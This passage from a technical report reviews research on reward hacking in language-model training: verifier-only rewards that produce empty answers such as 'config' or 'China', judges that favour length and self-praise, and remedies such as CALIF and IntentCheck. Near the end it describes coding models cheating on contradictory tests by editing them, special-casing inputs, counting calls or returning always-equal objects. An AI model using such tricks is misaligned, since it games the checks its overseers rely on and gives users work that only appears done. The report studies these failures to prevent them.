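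These gains may be less reliable than they look. On the HealthBench sample, training with the first pair of judges led to a score of 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the filter removed 2% of answers, and 0.330 when it removed 5%. It is hard to see why removing 2% should hurt and removing 5% should help, so much of the difference may be variation between training runs. On scientific questions, where the researchers did repeat the training with five seeds, the advantage over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant.

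In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a single judge but ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward when that criterion is dropped. They measured quality with a stronger judge not used in training. For an 8-billion-parameter model on scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped at each step. Dropping criteria reduced the decline, but it would probably do little against CHERRL's bonus, which doesn't depend on any criterion.

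CHERRL's results also suggest why averaging and filtering could differ. Suppose that one of two judges adds a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise and the other adds nothing. Averaging leaves a bonus of 0.25, not far below the 0.3 that still produced hacking for other features. Filtering would drop the answer because the judges' scores differ by 0.5, so self-praise would no longer be rewarded. Nobody has run this test, and it assumes that the judges otherwise agree. If both judges shared the preference, the filter would leave it in the reward. Length may be such a case, since Liu and colleagues report answer length for four judges, and all four made the policy's answers longer. With GPT-4o-mini, an explicit length penalty during training cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and slightly raised the score on the sample.

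## Reasoning models rewarded only for the right answer

A reward that doesn't favor length, bold type or self-praise can still fail to measure whether a model follows instructions. One example is a reward of 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training on this reward helped produce today's *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer.

When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, correct answers gain probability and incorrect ones lose it in the formula for the ideal trained policy. Adherence changes only if the model's correct answers to a prompt follow the constraints more or less often than its incorrect ones. For example, if the model needs 300 words of working to solve a problem, its correct answers might break a 50-word limit more often than its incorrect ones.

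### Maths problems with conditions attached

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a benchmark that measures how well reasoning models follow instructions when solving maths problems, the kind of task they practise most. Its 420 problems range from primary-school word problems to competition questions, and each comes with one to three conditions that a program can check. The 15 kinds of condition cover length, wording and language, format, and how the answer starts and ends. For example, one forbids commas and another requires an exact closing phrase.

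The benchmark scores adherence in two ways. *Soft accuracy* is the share of a problem's conditions that the answer meets, and *hard accuracy* is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets two of three conditions gets a soft accuracy of 0.67 and a hard accuracy of 0. The benchmark checks the mathematics separately.

The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, reached a hard accuracy of 50.71% and a soft accuracy of 67.06%. Size was a poor predictor of adherence, since a 70-billion-parameter model (41.43%) scored below Qwen3-4B (44.05%). Adherence was lower on harder problems. Qwen3-14B met every condition on 71% of the primary-school problems but only 20% of those from AIME, a difficult competition. The researchers capped each output at 16,384 tokens, so part of that gap may come from models running out of room before finishing an answer.

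Fu and colleagues see a trade-off between intelligence and obedience. They point out that, for four models, answers that were both correct and compliant were rarer than answers that were only one of the two. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because unrelated abilities would give much the same pattern whenever both success rates are below 50%. For example, Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems and met all the conditions on 28%. If correctness and compliance were independent, 9% of its answers would be both, 23% only correct and 19% only compliant.

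When the prompt included the conditions, 21 of the 23 models solved fewer problems. The smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 52.86% to 31.67%, though Qwen3-32B lost less than three points. Conditions do make it harder for models to solve problems, but this doesn't show whether *training* a model to solve problems makes it worse at following conditions.

### The large drops came from imitation

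The study compares the strict accuracy of three reasoning models on IFEval with that of the instruction-tuned models they were built from.

| Instruction-tuned model | IFEval | Reasoning model built from it | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.38 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.96 | s1-32B | 58.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.03 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.11 |

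A reward that checks only for the right answer can't directly explain the drops, because no reward scored these models' answers during the training in question. The study's main results table marks the first two reasoning models as trained by imitation alone, with no reinforcement learning. OlympicCoder-32B lacks the mark there but has it in three more detailed tables in the appendix, so the omission is probably a mistake.

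Reinforcement learning may have affected the first model indirectly, because that model learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which did go through reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-R1 wasn't trained only for correctness either. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, was rewarded for accuracy and format, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero's answers as hard to read and prone to mixing languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in further stages, including one in which it imitated selected answers mixed with ordinary non-reasoning examples, and a later one that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the imitation stage as restoring general abilities.

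A simpler explanation is that the models lost some of their earlier tuning, as the imitation-only copy in the checklist study seems to have done. Worked solutions to maths and programming problems give a model little practice at following requests such as avoiding commas. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on maths by imitation changed more from their starting point than models trained with a reward, and that their gains carried over less well to other tasks.

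### Runs that did use a reward

Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a later part of their study. They trained each of four small Qwen models in several ways, using about 40,000 maths problems. For imitation, they collected 18,000 correct solutions from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer. One variant added 0.1 to the reward for marking off the reasoning with special tags, which has nothing to do with the user's conditions. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF.

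| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation, then reward | Reward only | Reward with bonus for tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

The correctness reward lowered adherence in all four models, but in three of them the drop was between two and eight problems out of 420. Only Qwen2.5-7B had a large drop, from 67 problems to 44, and imitation lowered its score by more than the reward did. Applying the reward after imitation changed the score by at most three problems in either direction.

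The bonus for tags recovered 17 of the 23 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had lost. Perhaps a clear boundary between working and answer makes conditions easier to keep. But the model trained with the bonus also improved less at maths, so it may just have changed less. The bonus made little difference on the other three models.

These runs provide little evidence about whether a correctness reward can undo instruction tuning, because the starting models hardly followed instructions to begin with and appear not to have been instruction-tuned. The missing experiment would train a model like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correctness alone.

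Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, also started from models without instruction tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, again rewarding only a correct final answer. To measure the reward's effect more closely, they then sampled 32 answers to every prompt in IFEval and IFBench and recorded how many passed.

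| Starting model | Benchmark | Change in average pass rate (points) | Change in prompts with at least one pass in 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Average adherence rose on prompts unrelated to maths. The policies also became more predictable, with nearly every answer now passing on some prompts and none passing on others. If a policy succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 32 attempts is 81%. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the probability is 15%.

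That second effect matters for later training, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails. It doesn't seem to have prevented learning here. Further training the maths model with a reward for meeting constraints still raised its average scores on both benchmarks, although its maths got much worse.

They also tested separately trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 290 MathIF prompts. Training on correctness raised the share of correct answers from 35.9% to 47.2%, while the share that met all the conditions barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%. Before training, correct answers met the conditions about as often as incorrect ones (26.2% against 24.3%). If those two rates stay fixed and 47.2% of answers become correct, the formula for the ideal policy gives an overall adherence of 25.2%, close to the observed result. This calculation is rough because it pools the prompts,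 whereas the formula applies to each prompt separately.

The same held for instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) asks models to reason in a given language, format or length. Even the best of the open models it covered, which included GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, complied in fewer than 25% of their reasoning texts. Wei and colleagues' model complied 23.9% of the time before maths training and 23.5% after it, so its low compliance doesn't seem to come from the correctness reward, even though that reward doesn't score the reasoning.

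Wei and colleagues trained each configuration only once, but their results still make it hard to argue that a correctness reward generally makes models worse at following instructions. The effect seems to depend on the starting model and the length of its reasoning.

### Does the reasoning itself get in the way?

When a model reasons for thousands of tokens before answering, an instruction that came before the reasoning may have less influence on the answer. Fu and colleagues sorted answers by the length of their reasoning and found that adherence to instructions was lower when the reasoning was longer. Hard problems both lengthen the reasoning and lower adherence, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes the drop.

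Their interventions are better evidence. In one, they added the word "Wait" whenever a small distilled model tried to stop reasoning. As the number of these forced extensions rose from two to eight, soft accuracy on primary-school problems fell steadily. The model's weights never changed, so further training did not cause the fall. In another, they repeated the conditions at the end of the reasoning. Hard accuracy for Qwen3-32B rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model could evidently meet many of the conditions it had been breaking. However, a reminder just before the answer might help no matter how far back the conditions first appeared, and the study has no control for that.

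In a third experiment, the researchers continued training the small distilled model on correctness but gave no reward to answers longer than a set maximum. Hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 19.05% with a maximum of about 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.29% with 8,000. Maths accuracy, by contrast, fell from 36.13% to 28.73% under the tighter limit and rose to 39.82% under the looser one. So a reward for correctness may harm adherence mainly by encouraging longer reasoning. However, the difference in hard accuracy between these two runs is only 20 problems, and accuracy didn't fall steadily as the limit rose (it was 16.43% at 2,000 tokens and 16.91% at 4,000).

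*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning without further training, by prompting models to reason step by step before answering. This lowered adherence to instructions on IFEval in 13 of 14 models, with Llama 3 8B Instruct dropping from 75.2% to 59.0%. A review of the answers found that reasoning sometimes helped with structure or unusual wording requests. In the failures, models planned the content and forgot a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that the user had ruled out. Adding such an explanation is overshoot, and here it appeared without any change to the reward.

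To explain it, they looked at *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it writes the next one. They averaged the weight that fell on the words stating the constraints:

α = (1/|C|) · Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

Here C is the set of constraint tokens and aⱼ is the attention on token j. During the final answer, α was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger in cases where reasoning did harm.

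Some of that drop is inevitable. Attention weights over the visible text sum to 1, so any added text takes a share. If the reasoning receives half of the total, the average weight on the prompt's tokens halves, even if the constraints matter as much as before relative to the rest of the prompt. The difference between harmful and helpful cases is more informative, but it is a correlation, and Li and colleagues did not change the attention to test whether adherence would change too. They also found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and adherence, which fits poorly with the distance account, although reasoning about an IFEval prompt is probably much shorter than reasoning about a competition problem.

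Models with built-in reasoning lose much less. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested Qwen3 models at five sizes with thinking mode on and off, keeping the weights and prompts the same. Thinking lowered strict IFEval accuracy by 0.55 to 3.52 points. In four Hunyuan models from Tencent, it made no difference or raised accuracy by up to 3.33 points.

Those averages hide a good deal of movement, because 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse in the Qwen3 models. Thinking helped with conditions that require counting or coordination across the whole answer. It hurt with conditions on exact local form, where a single stray comma fails the answer, and lowered the pass rate on these by 8.5 points. Much of this loss came from longer final answers. Among pairs of answers whose lengths were within 30% of each other, the loss was 1.6 points.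 (That comparison leaves out the prompts on which thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the problem.)

Compared with these small effects, the distilled models' drops of 12 to 23 points look too large to come from reasoning alone. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that training by imitation also contributed to the drops.

### Adding adherence to the reward

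A reward for meeting constraints can restore much of a reasoning model's lost ability to follow instructions. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, did this without using a stronger model as a judge. They built instructions with one to five constraints, adding them one at a time. Programs checked the constraints they could, such as a required format. For the rest, such as writing in a certain author's style, they trained a small reward model. They got its training labels for free by counting an answer written with the constraint in the prompt as meeting it, and an answer written before the constraint was added as missing it. The reward for an instruction was the average over its constraints.

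They mixed these instructions with about 6,400 maths and science questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and trained with GRPO. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval's loose score. Its average on six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0, as gains elsewhere offset a drop in competition maths (from 38.7 to 36.0 on AIME 2025). No prompt in this recipe rewards the model for solving a problem correctly while also following constraints, which is the combination MathIF tests.

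When the researchers removed the programs and let the learned reward model score every constraint, the policy scored only 67.5% on IFEval. On Collie, a benchmark with constraints unlike those in training, its score fell from 27.0 to 20.1, below the 25.2 it had before any of this training. The researchers attributed this to reward hacking. If the reward model misjudged word counts, for instance, the policy could exploit the error.

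The group's follow-up, *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to more models. A 14-billion-parameter distilled model rose from 74.9% to 83.7% on IFEval. For comparison, training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate examples through supervised fine-tuning raised its score by only one point. The figures for the run without programs match the earlier ones, so they don't count as a second test. Scores on some general benchmarks declined, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between following instructions and reasoning.

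That conflict is not inevitable. When *Soft-SVeRL* trained a model only on instruction-following prompts, the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. A reward that checks only constraints carries a different danger, which Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) document in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. The next section covers it.

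### Reasoning models in 2026

The strongest current models handle constraints far better than MathIF's 2025 results might suggest. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the length-training method of the same name, raises the number of constraints in each section of a document. Each increase lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 1.5%, Kimi K3's hardly at all, and the smaller GPT-5 nano's by 5.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning or of any reward, and the developers haven't published enough about their training to establish what made the difference.

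The reverse problem, in which constraints interfere with solving the task, has lasted longer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (January 2026) found that adding constraints still made models worse at the underlying task, across many kinds of constraint. A model can therefore score well on separate benchmarks for following instructions and solving problems, but do worse when a user's request combines the two.

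## Rewards that check only part of the request, and the easier tasks models do instead

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, can write a good explanation when asked for one. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers in the answer, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The reply contains five numbers, so the program that checks the constraint passed it. Yoon and colleagues, who report this case, had three AI judges rate how well each reply answered the question. The average rating was 9.33 out of 10 without the constraint and 2.00 with it.

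This is task substitution, since listing five numbers is easier than explaining something in a text that contains five numbers, and the verifier gives both the same score. Unlike the correctness rewards in the previous section, which measured the result and ignored the constraints, a verifier-only reward measures only the constraints. Developers still have good reasons to like such rewards, because verifiers take little compute and are consistent, and a polished tone doesn't affect their scores.

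### Full marks for empty answers

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts that each add one or two constraints to an ordinary request. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, rates instruction following by the benchmark's constraint score alone.

Yoon and colleagues ran current models on IFBench and also had the judges rate how well each answer met the request, ignoring the constraints. All the models they compared answered well when the prompt had no constraints. Adding the constraints lowered every model's rating, and the ratings fell most for the models with the best constraint scores.

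Some of this loss is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best such summary would be rather poor, and judges that see only the request can't allow for that. But a limit of five numbers leaves plenty of room for an explanation. The comparison between models doesn't show how they came to answer this way, and a training experiment is needed to find out.

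### Training on verifiers alone

Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already been through DPO, on ordinary requests with added constraints. There were 54 kinds of constraint, 25 from IFEval and 29 new ones, with none from IFBench. The reward depended only on the constraints the model met. IFBench accuracy rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

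For one of their sample outputs, the policy was asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit. The response had to contain at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The policy printed the keywords in bold over and over and did not mention flowers.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment in five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with thinking mode on and off, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. On average, the share of IFBench prompts on which the models met every constraint rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Answer quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale.

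An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave those quality ratings. Its prompt asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Asking about depth probably favours longer answers, and training had made the answers shorter. For the smallest model without thinking, the average fell from 485 tokens to 152. A bias towards length may therefore explain part of the drop in ratings. Pyatkin and colleagues also found that answers got worse after verifier-only training, but their AI judge, GPT-4.1, could have the same bias.

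One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The starting model met the constraint with three clear sentences and scored 7. After verifier-only training, the model answered only "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

Quality often fell even when the starting model's answer had already met the constraints, so the policy had nothing to gain by changing it. On prompts where both the starting model and the trained policy met the constraints, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points, compared with 2.05 on prompts that only the trained policy passed. The policy seems to have picked up a general habit of giving brief, empty answers, even where a proper answer would have earned the same reward. Quality fell most for constraints on individual words, where constraint scores also rose most.

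The same pattern appears in OLMo 3, a family of open models released with checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave worse answers. Reinforcement learning also trained the models on other tasks, so we can't tell from these pairs whether the verifiers caused the pattern.

### What the verifier leaves out

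Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part of the reward. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. A good answer should be likely given both x and c, and that probability splits as follows:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x)

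The first term is high when the answer meets the constraints, and a verifier can replace it. The second is high when the answer is a plausible reply to the request by itself. A verifier-only reward includes only the first term, so it scores "Config" highly even though "Config" does very badly on the second.

In theory, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model supplies the second term, since the starting model would hardly ever reply "config". A verifier gives every passing answer the same reward, so the ideal policy would be close to the starting model with its failing answers removed, and the ratio of good answers to empty ones would stay the same.

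A real network can't filter its own answers like this. It learns habits that tend to pass, and extreme brevity is a reliable one, because a one-word answer can't repeat a word too often. The penalty barely discourages it. Suppose the starting model would reply "config" once in a billion attempts. A policy that always gives that reply has a KL divergence of ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7. With the β of 0.001 that Yoon and colleagues used, the charge is about 0.02, so a gain of two percentage points in the pass rate would pay for it. (This is a rough figure, since training software may average the penalty over tokens.)

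A higher β preserves answer quality, but only by preventing almost all learning. With β at 0.05, the smallest model kept its original quality of 3.98, and its constraint score rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

### Rewarding plausible answers, within limits

The obvious repair is to add the missing term to the reward. The starting model π₀ can provide it by reading the request without its constraints and working out how probable it finds the policy's answer. Averaged over the answer's tokens, this is

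ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A value near 0 means that the starting model gives each next token a high probability. Yoon and colleagues first tried a bonus that grew with this likelihood, and the policy learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model gives it a high probability of appearing again, so each repetition raises the average. During training, answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71% to 18%.

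Their solution, *CALIF* (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), pays for likelihood only within a certain range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. Both answers are then scored as replies to the request alone, which gives a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. If v is the fraction of constraints that a new answer meets, its reward is

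- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

The lower bound is how plausible the model's constrained answers were before training. An answer below it may neglect the request, so it gets no bonus. The upper bound is how plausible an answer written without constraints is. An answer above it is suspiciously predictable and gets nothing, even if it meets every constraint.

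Suppose the bounds are −1.8 and −1.2. A "config" at −5 that meets both of a prompt's constraints gets a reward of 1.0, a proper answer at −1.5 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.7 gets 0. A plausible answer that meets only one of the two constraints gets 0.6, so the 0.1 bonus doesn't make up for the missed constraint. This holds even with five constraints, the most in the training data, because missing one lowers the reward by 0.2.

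When every answer in a group passes, even a bonus of 0.1 may be the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO magnifies such differences. This probably helps explain why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1.0.

The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B without thinking.

| Reward | Prompts with all constraints met | Answer quality (1–10) | Average tokens |
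|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus simple likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

Removing the lower bound brought back the short, empty answers, and removing the upper bound brought back some of the padding.

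Across all five settings, CALIF raised the average constraint score from 26.98% to 34.64%, about 43% of the gain from the verifier-only reward. Quality rose slightly to 4.59 out of 10, which is still low.

The comparison between CALIF and the verifier-only reward is close to the controlled experiment described at the start of this report, since only the reward differed. The results also agreed across five settings, so there is good evidence that the verifier-only reward caused the policies to neglect the request. The judge is again the weakest part of this evidence. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the CALIF-trained model's answer on 1,065 of 1,500 prompts and the verifier-only model's answer on 222. On three other benchmarks, which score answers against lists of requirements, models trained with CALIF beat the starting models on 40 of 45 measures, while models trained with the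 verifier-only reward beat them on 14.

### Making the request something to check

A team at AI21 Labs tried a different approach in *LIFT*, the benchmark paper mentioned in the previous section. Each training example is a request for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. A program checks some constraints, such as writing the section in German or using the word "tournament" at least three times. Others state what the section must cover, and an AI judge reads only that section to decide whether it does. Below, *scoped-constraint training* refers to this approach.

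The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on these scoped-constraint data and, separately, on Pyatkin and colleagues' verifier-only data. With the verifier-only data, the median length of answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and 18 after 390. At step 390, 38% of the answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. With the scoped constraints, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

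One prompt in the verifier-only run asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The policy answered "China" and received full marks.

The policy probably had no other way to pass, since a chapter that uses "the" only four times is nearly impossible to write. Pyatkin and colleagues had people check that each request in IFBench was compatible with its constraints, but for the training prompts they describe only a filter for constraints that contradict each other. Some of the hacking may therefore come from prompts that a policy can pass only by abandoning the task, and the habit could spread to prompts where a full answer was possible.

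Answers differed in length between the two runs partly because of the prompts, since a request for a document calls for a longer answer. The researchers also trained on a version without outlines, written to look like the verifier-only prompts. Answers didn't collapse in that run either, though the topics still differed. A cleaner test would use identical prompts and switch the content checks on and off.

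Scoped-constraint training did little to improve performance on other kinds of constraints. It raised the score on the team's own benchmark by 39.9 points. On IFBench, it raised the score by 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the verifier-only data. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which neither dataset imitates, scores rose by 0.9 and 0.3 points with scoped-constraint training and fell by 1.8 and 0.8 with the verifier-only data. The differences on these last two benchmarks are small enough to be noise.

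Under the researchers' formula, an answer that meets the formal constraints but has no real content can earn half the reward, though they argue that it earns almost nothing. Apart from a 10% share for following the outline, all constraints count equally, whether a program or a judge checks them. In a task with no outline and two constraints of each kind, an empty answer that passes both program checks would earn 0.5. The other half of the reward still depends on content, which seems to have been enough to keep the policy from writing empty answers.

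The judge's leniency could become a problem in longer training. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones on 305 answers. It rejected only 6 of the 227 answers that people accepted, but it accepted 45 of the 78 that people rejected. It might accept a description of a section in place of the section itself, much like the overviews that replaced answers in the checklist study.

### Code written for the tests

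A coding task comes with a specification, which describes what the program should do, and often with tests, which run the program on a few inputs and compare the results with expected values. If passing the tests earns the reward, the tests are the verifiers and the specification is the request. A function meant to double any number could pass tests on 2 and 5 by returning 4 and 10 for those inputs and doing nothing else.

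In its system card for Claude 4, quoted by Taucher (2025) in *Zulip Chat Archive*, Anthropic distinguishes *hard-coding* (writing code that directly outputs the expected values) from *special-casing* (writing solutions that aren't general enough). It also acknowledges that its earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended towards such behaviour.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models do this by changing tests so that they contradict the specification. Its "one-off" tasks alter a single expected value, for instance by requiring f(2) to be 5 when the specification makes it 4. Its "conflicting" tasks keep the original test and add a contradictory copy, so passing both requires cheating. The prompt tells the model to follow the specification, to stop and report any flawed test, and not to modify the tests. Any solution that passes therefore violates the instructions.

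On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which are based on bugs in real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off versions of shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code to handle the test inputs as special cases, wrote a function that counted its calls and changed its answer based on the count, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

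The wording of the prompt strongly affected the rate. On the short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strict one. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 still had rates above 85% when the prompt asked only for a function matching the specification and didn't mention passing the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting models flag a task for human attention and stop cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

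These results fit the idea that training made passing tests a default goal, but they can't confirm it. Zhong and colleagues did not train any models, and the developers haven't published enough about how they rewarded theirs to settle the question. A model might also have learned from human-written code that a program should usually do what its tests require.

More recent models still do this, though perhaps less often. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged such shortcuts. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with 40 attempts. If so, the models differed by only three attempts when the prompt didn't discourage shortcuts. Anthropic has since released newer models, including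 Claude Opus 5, described in its *System Card* (2026) of July 24.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped the models from editing the tests, but did not stop them from writing code that special-cased the tests.

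### What each remedy costs

Training on written answers can't use hidden tests in the same way, because the user's constraints are in the prompt. The remedies instead add a measure of whether the answer addresses the request.

Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward. A reward model gives each answer a score S, and the verifier's reward V is adjusted according to whether S exceeds 7, roughly the reward model's average:

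- V + 1, if V is above zero and S is above 7
- V − 0.5, if V is above zero and S is 7 or less
- V, if V is zero or less

Tülu 3 8B then scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval, close to its original 33.5%. But it scored 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% with the verifier-only reward, so it kept less than a quarter of the gain. On IFEval, it scored 86.1% instead of 92.2%. The two runs differed in other settings, such as the number of answers per prompt, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

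The size of the adjustment could explain much of it. Suppose each constraint met adds 1 to V. An attractive answer that meets one of two constraints earns 1 + 1 = 2, while a plainer answer that meets both earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The policy then gains more by raising its reward model score than by meeting the second constraint. As in the earlier sections, a preference for length or polish outweighs adherence. The method also requires running a reward model on the answers throughout training.

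*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. If a prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, for example, a policy can pass the format check by returning the literal text "<<title>>". The paper's *IntentCheck* uses an AI judge to decide, yes or no, whether the answer does what the user wanted. An answer earns the reward only if it passes this check and every other one, so an attractive answer that breaks a constraint doesn't earn it.

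To measure hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote "trip wire" prompts, not used in training, that invite known tricks: copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries, repeating a word to reach a required count, and copying section markers. They report that IntentCheck cut the rate of these tricks from 14.53% to 7.60%. When programs were the only reward, the rate peaked at 65.74%. As in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not solve the problem.

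A policy trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, while the best policy trained with it scored 87.43%. A developer who relied on IFEval would have chosen the policy that cheated more. But the trip wires detect only the tricks their designers thought of, and the answer "China" fits none of the four.

IntentCheck needs a capable judge for every answer. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 32-billion-parameter judge, its average on 12 general benchmarks stayed about the same (66.95 before, 67.18 after). With a judge of its own size, the average fell to 64.70, although IFEval still improved by more than 9 points. A yes-or-no verdict also gives the policy no extra reward for improving an answer that is barely acceptable. And a judge that overlooks part of the request will reward answers that leave that part out.

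CALIF takes less computation than either because it needs no other model, only two sample answers per prompt before training and at most one extra pass of the starting model over each new answer. Yoon and colleagues compared it with rewards that gave the same 0.1 bonus to answers that an AI judge rated above average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Tülu 3 8B met the constraints on 26.89% of prompts and scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 29.78% and 5.23 with CALIF. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the figures were 41.00% and 5.32 with the judge and 43.33% and 4.95 with CALIF. The judge's advantage in quality may be partly artificial, because it had the same instructions during training as were used for the final ratings.

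CALIF's weakness is that a likely answer can still be wrong. A fluent answer could fall within the range despite containing a factual error or repeating a misconception the starting model already had. The lower bound could also fail for constraints that force unusual wording. The starting models met the constraints on only about 27% of IFBench prompts, so many of the answers that set the bound probably ignored the constraint and read like normal prose. A good answer that obeyed the alphabet rule might fall below that bound and get no more reward than an empty one. This problem may be rare, since quality held up across the types of constraint that Yoon and colleagues measured, but it could help explain why models trained with CALIF met fewer constraints than those trained with the verifier-only reward.

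## Coding agents that do more than they were asked

A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. A surrounding program, called a *framework*, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands are frameworks, and researchers can run several different models in each. Overshooting can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, where the user can skip the extra text, because the agent may have deleted something before the user looks.

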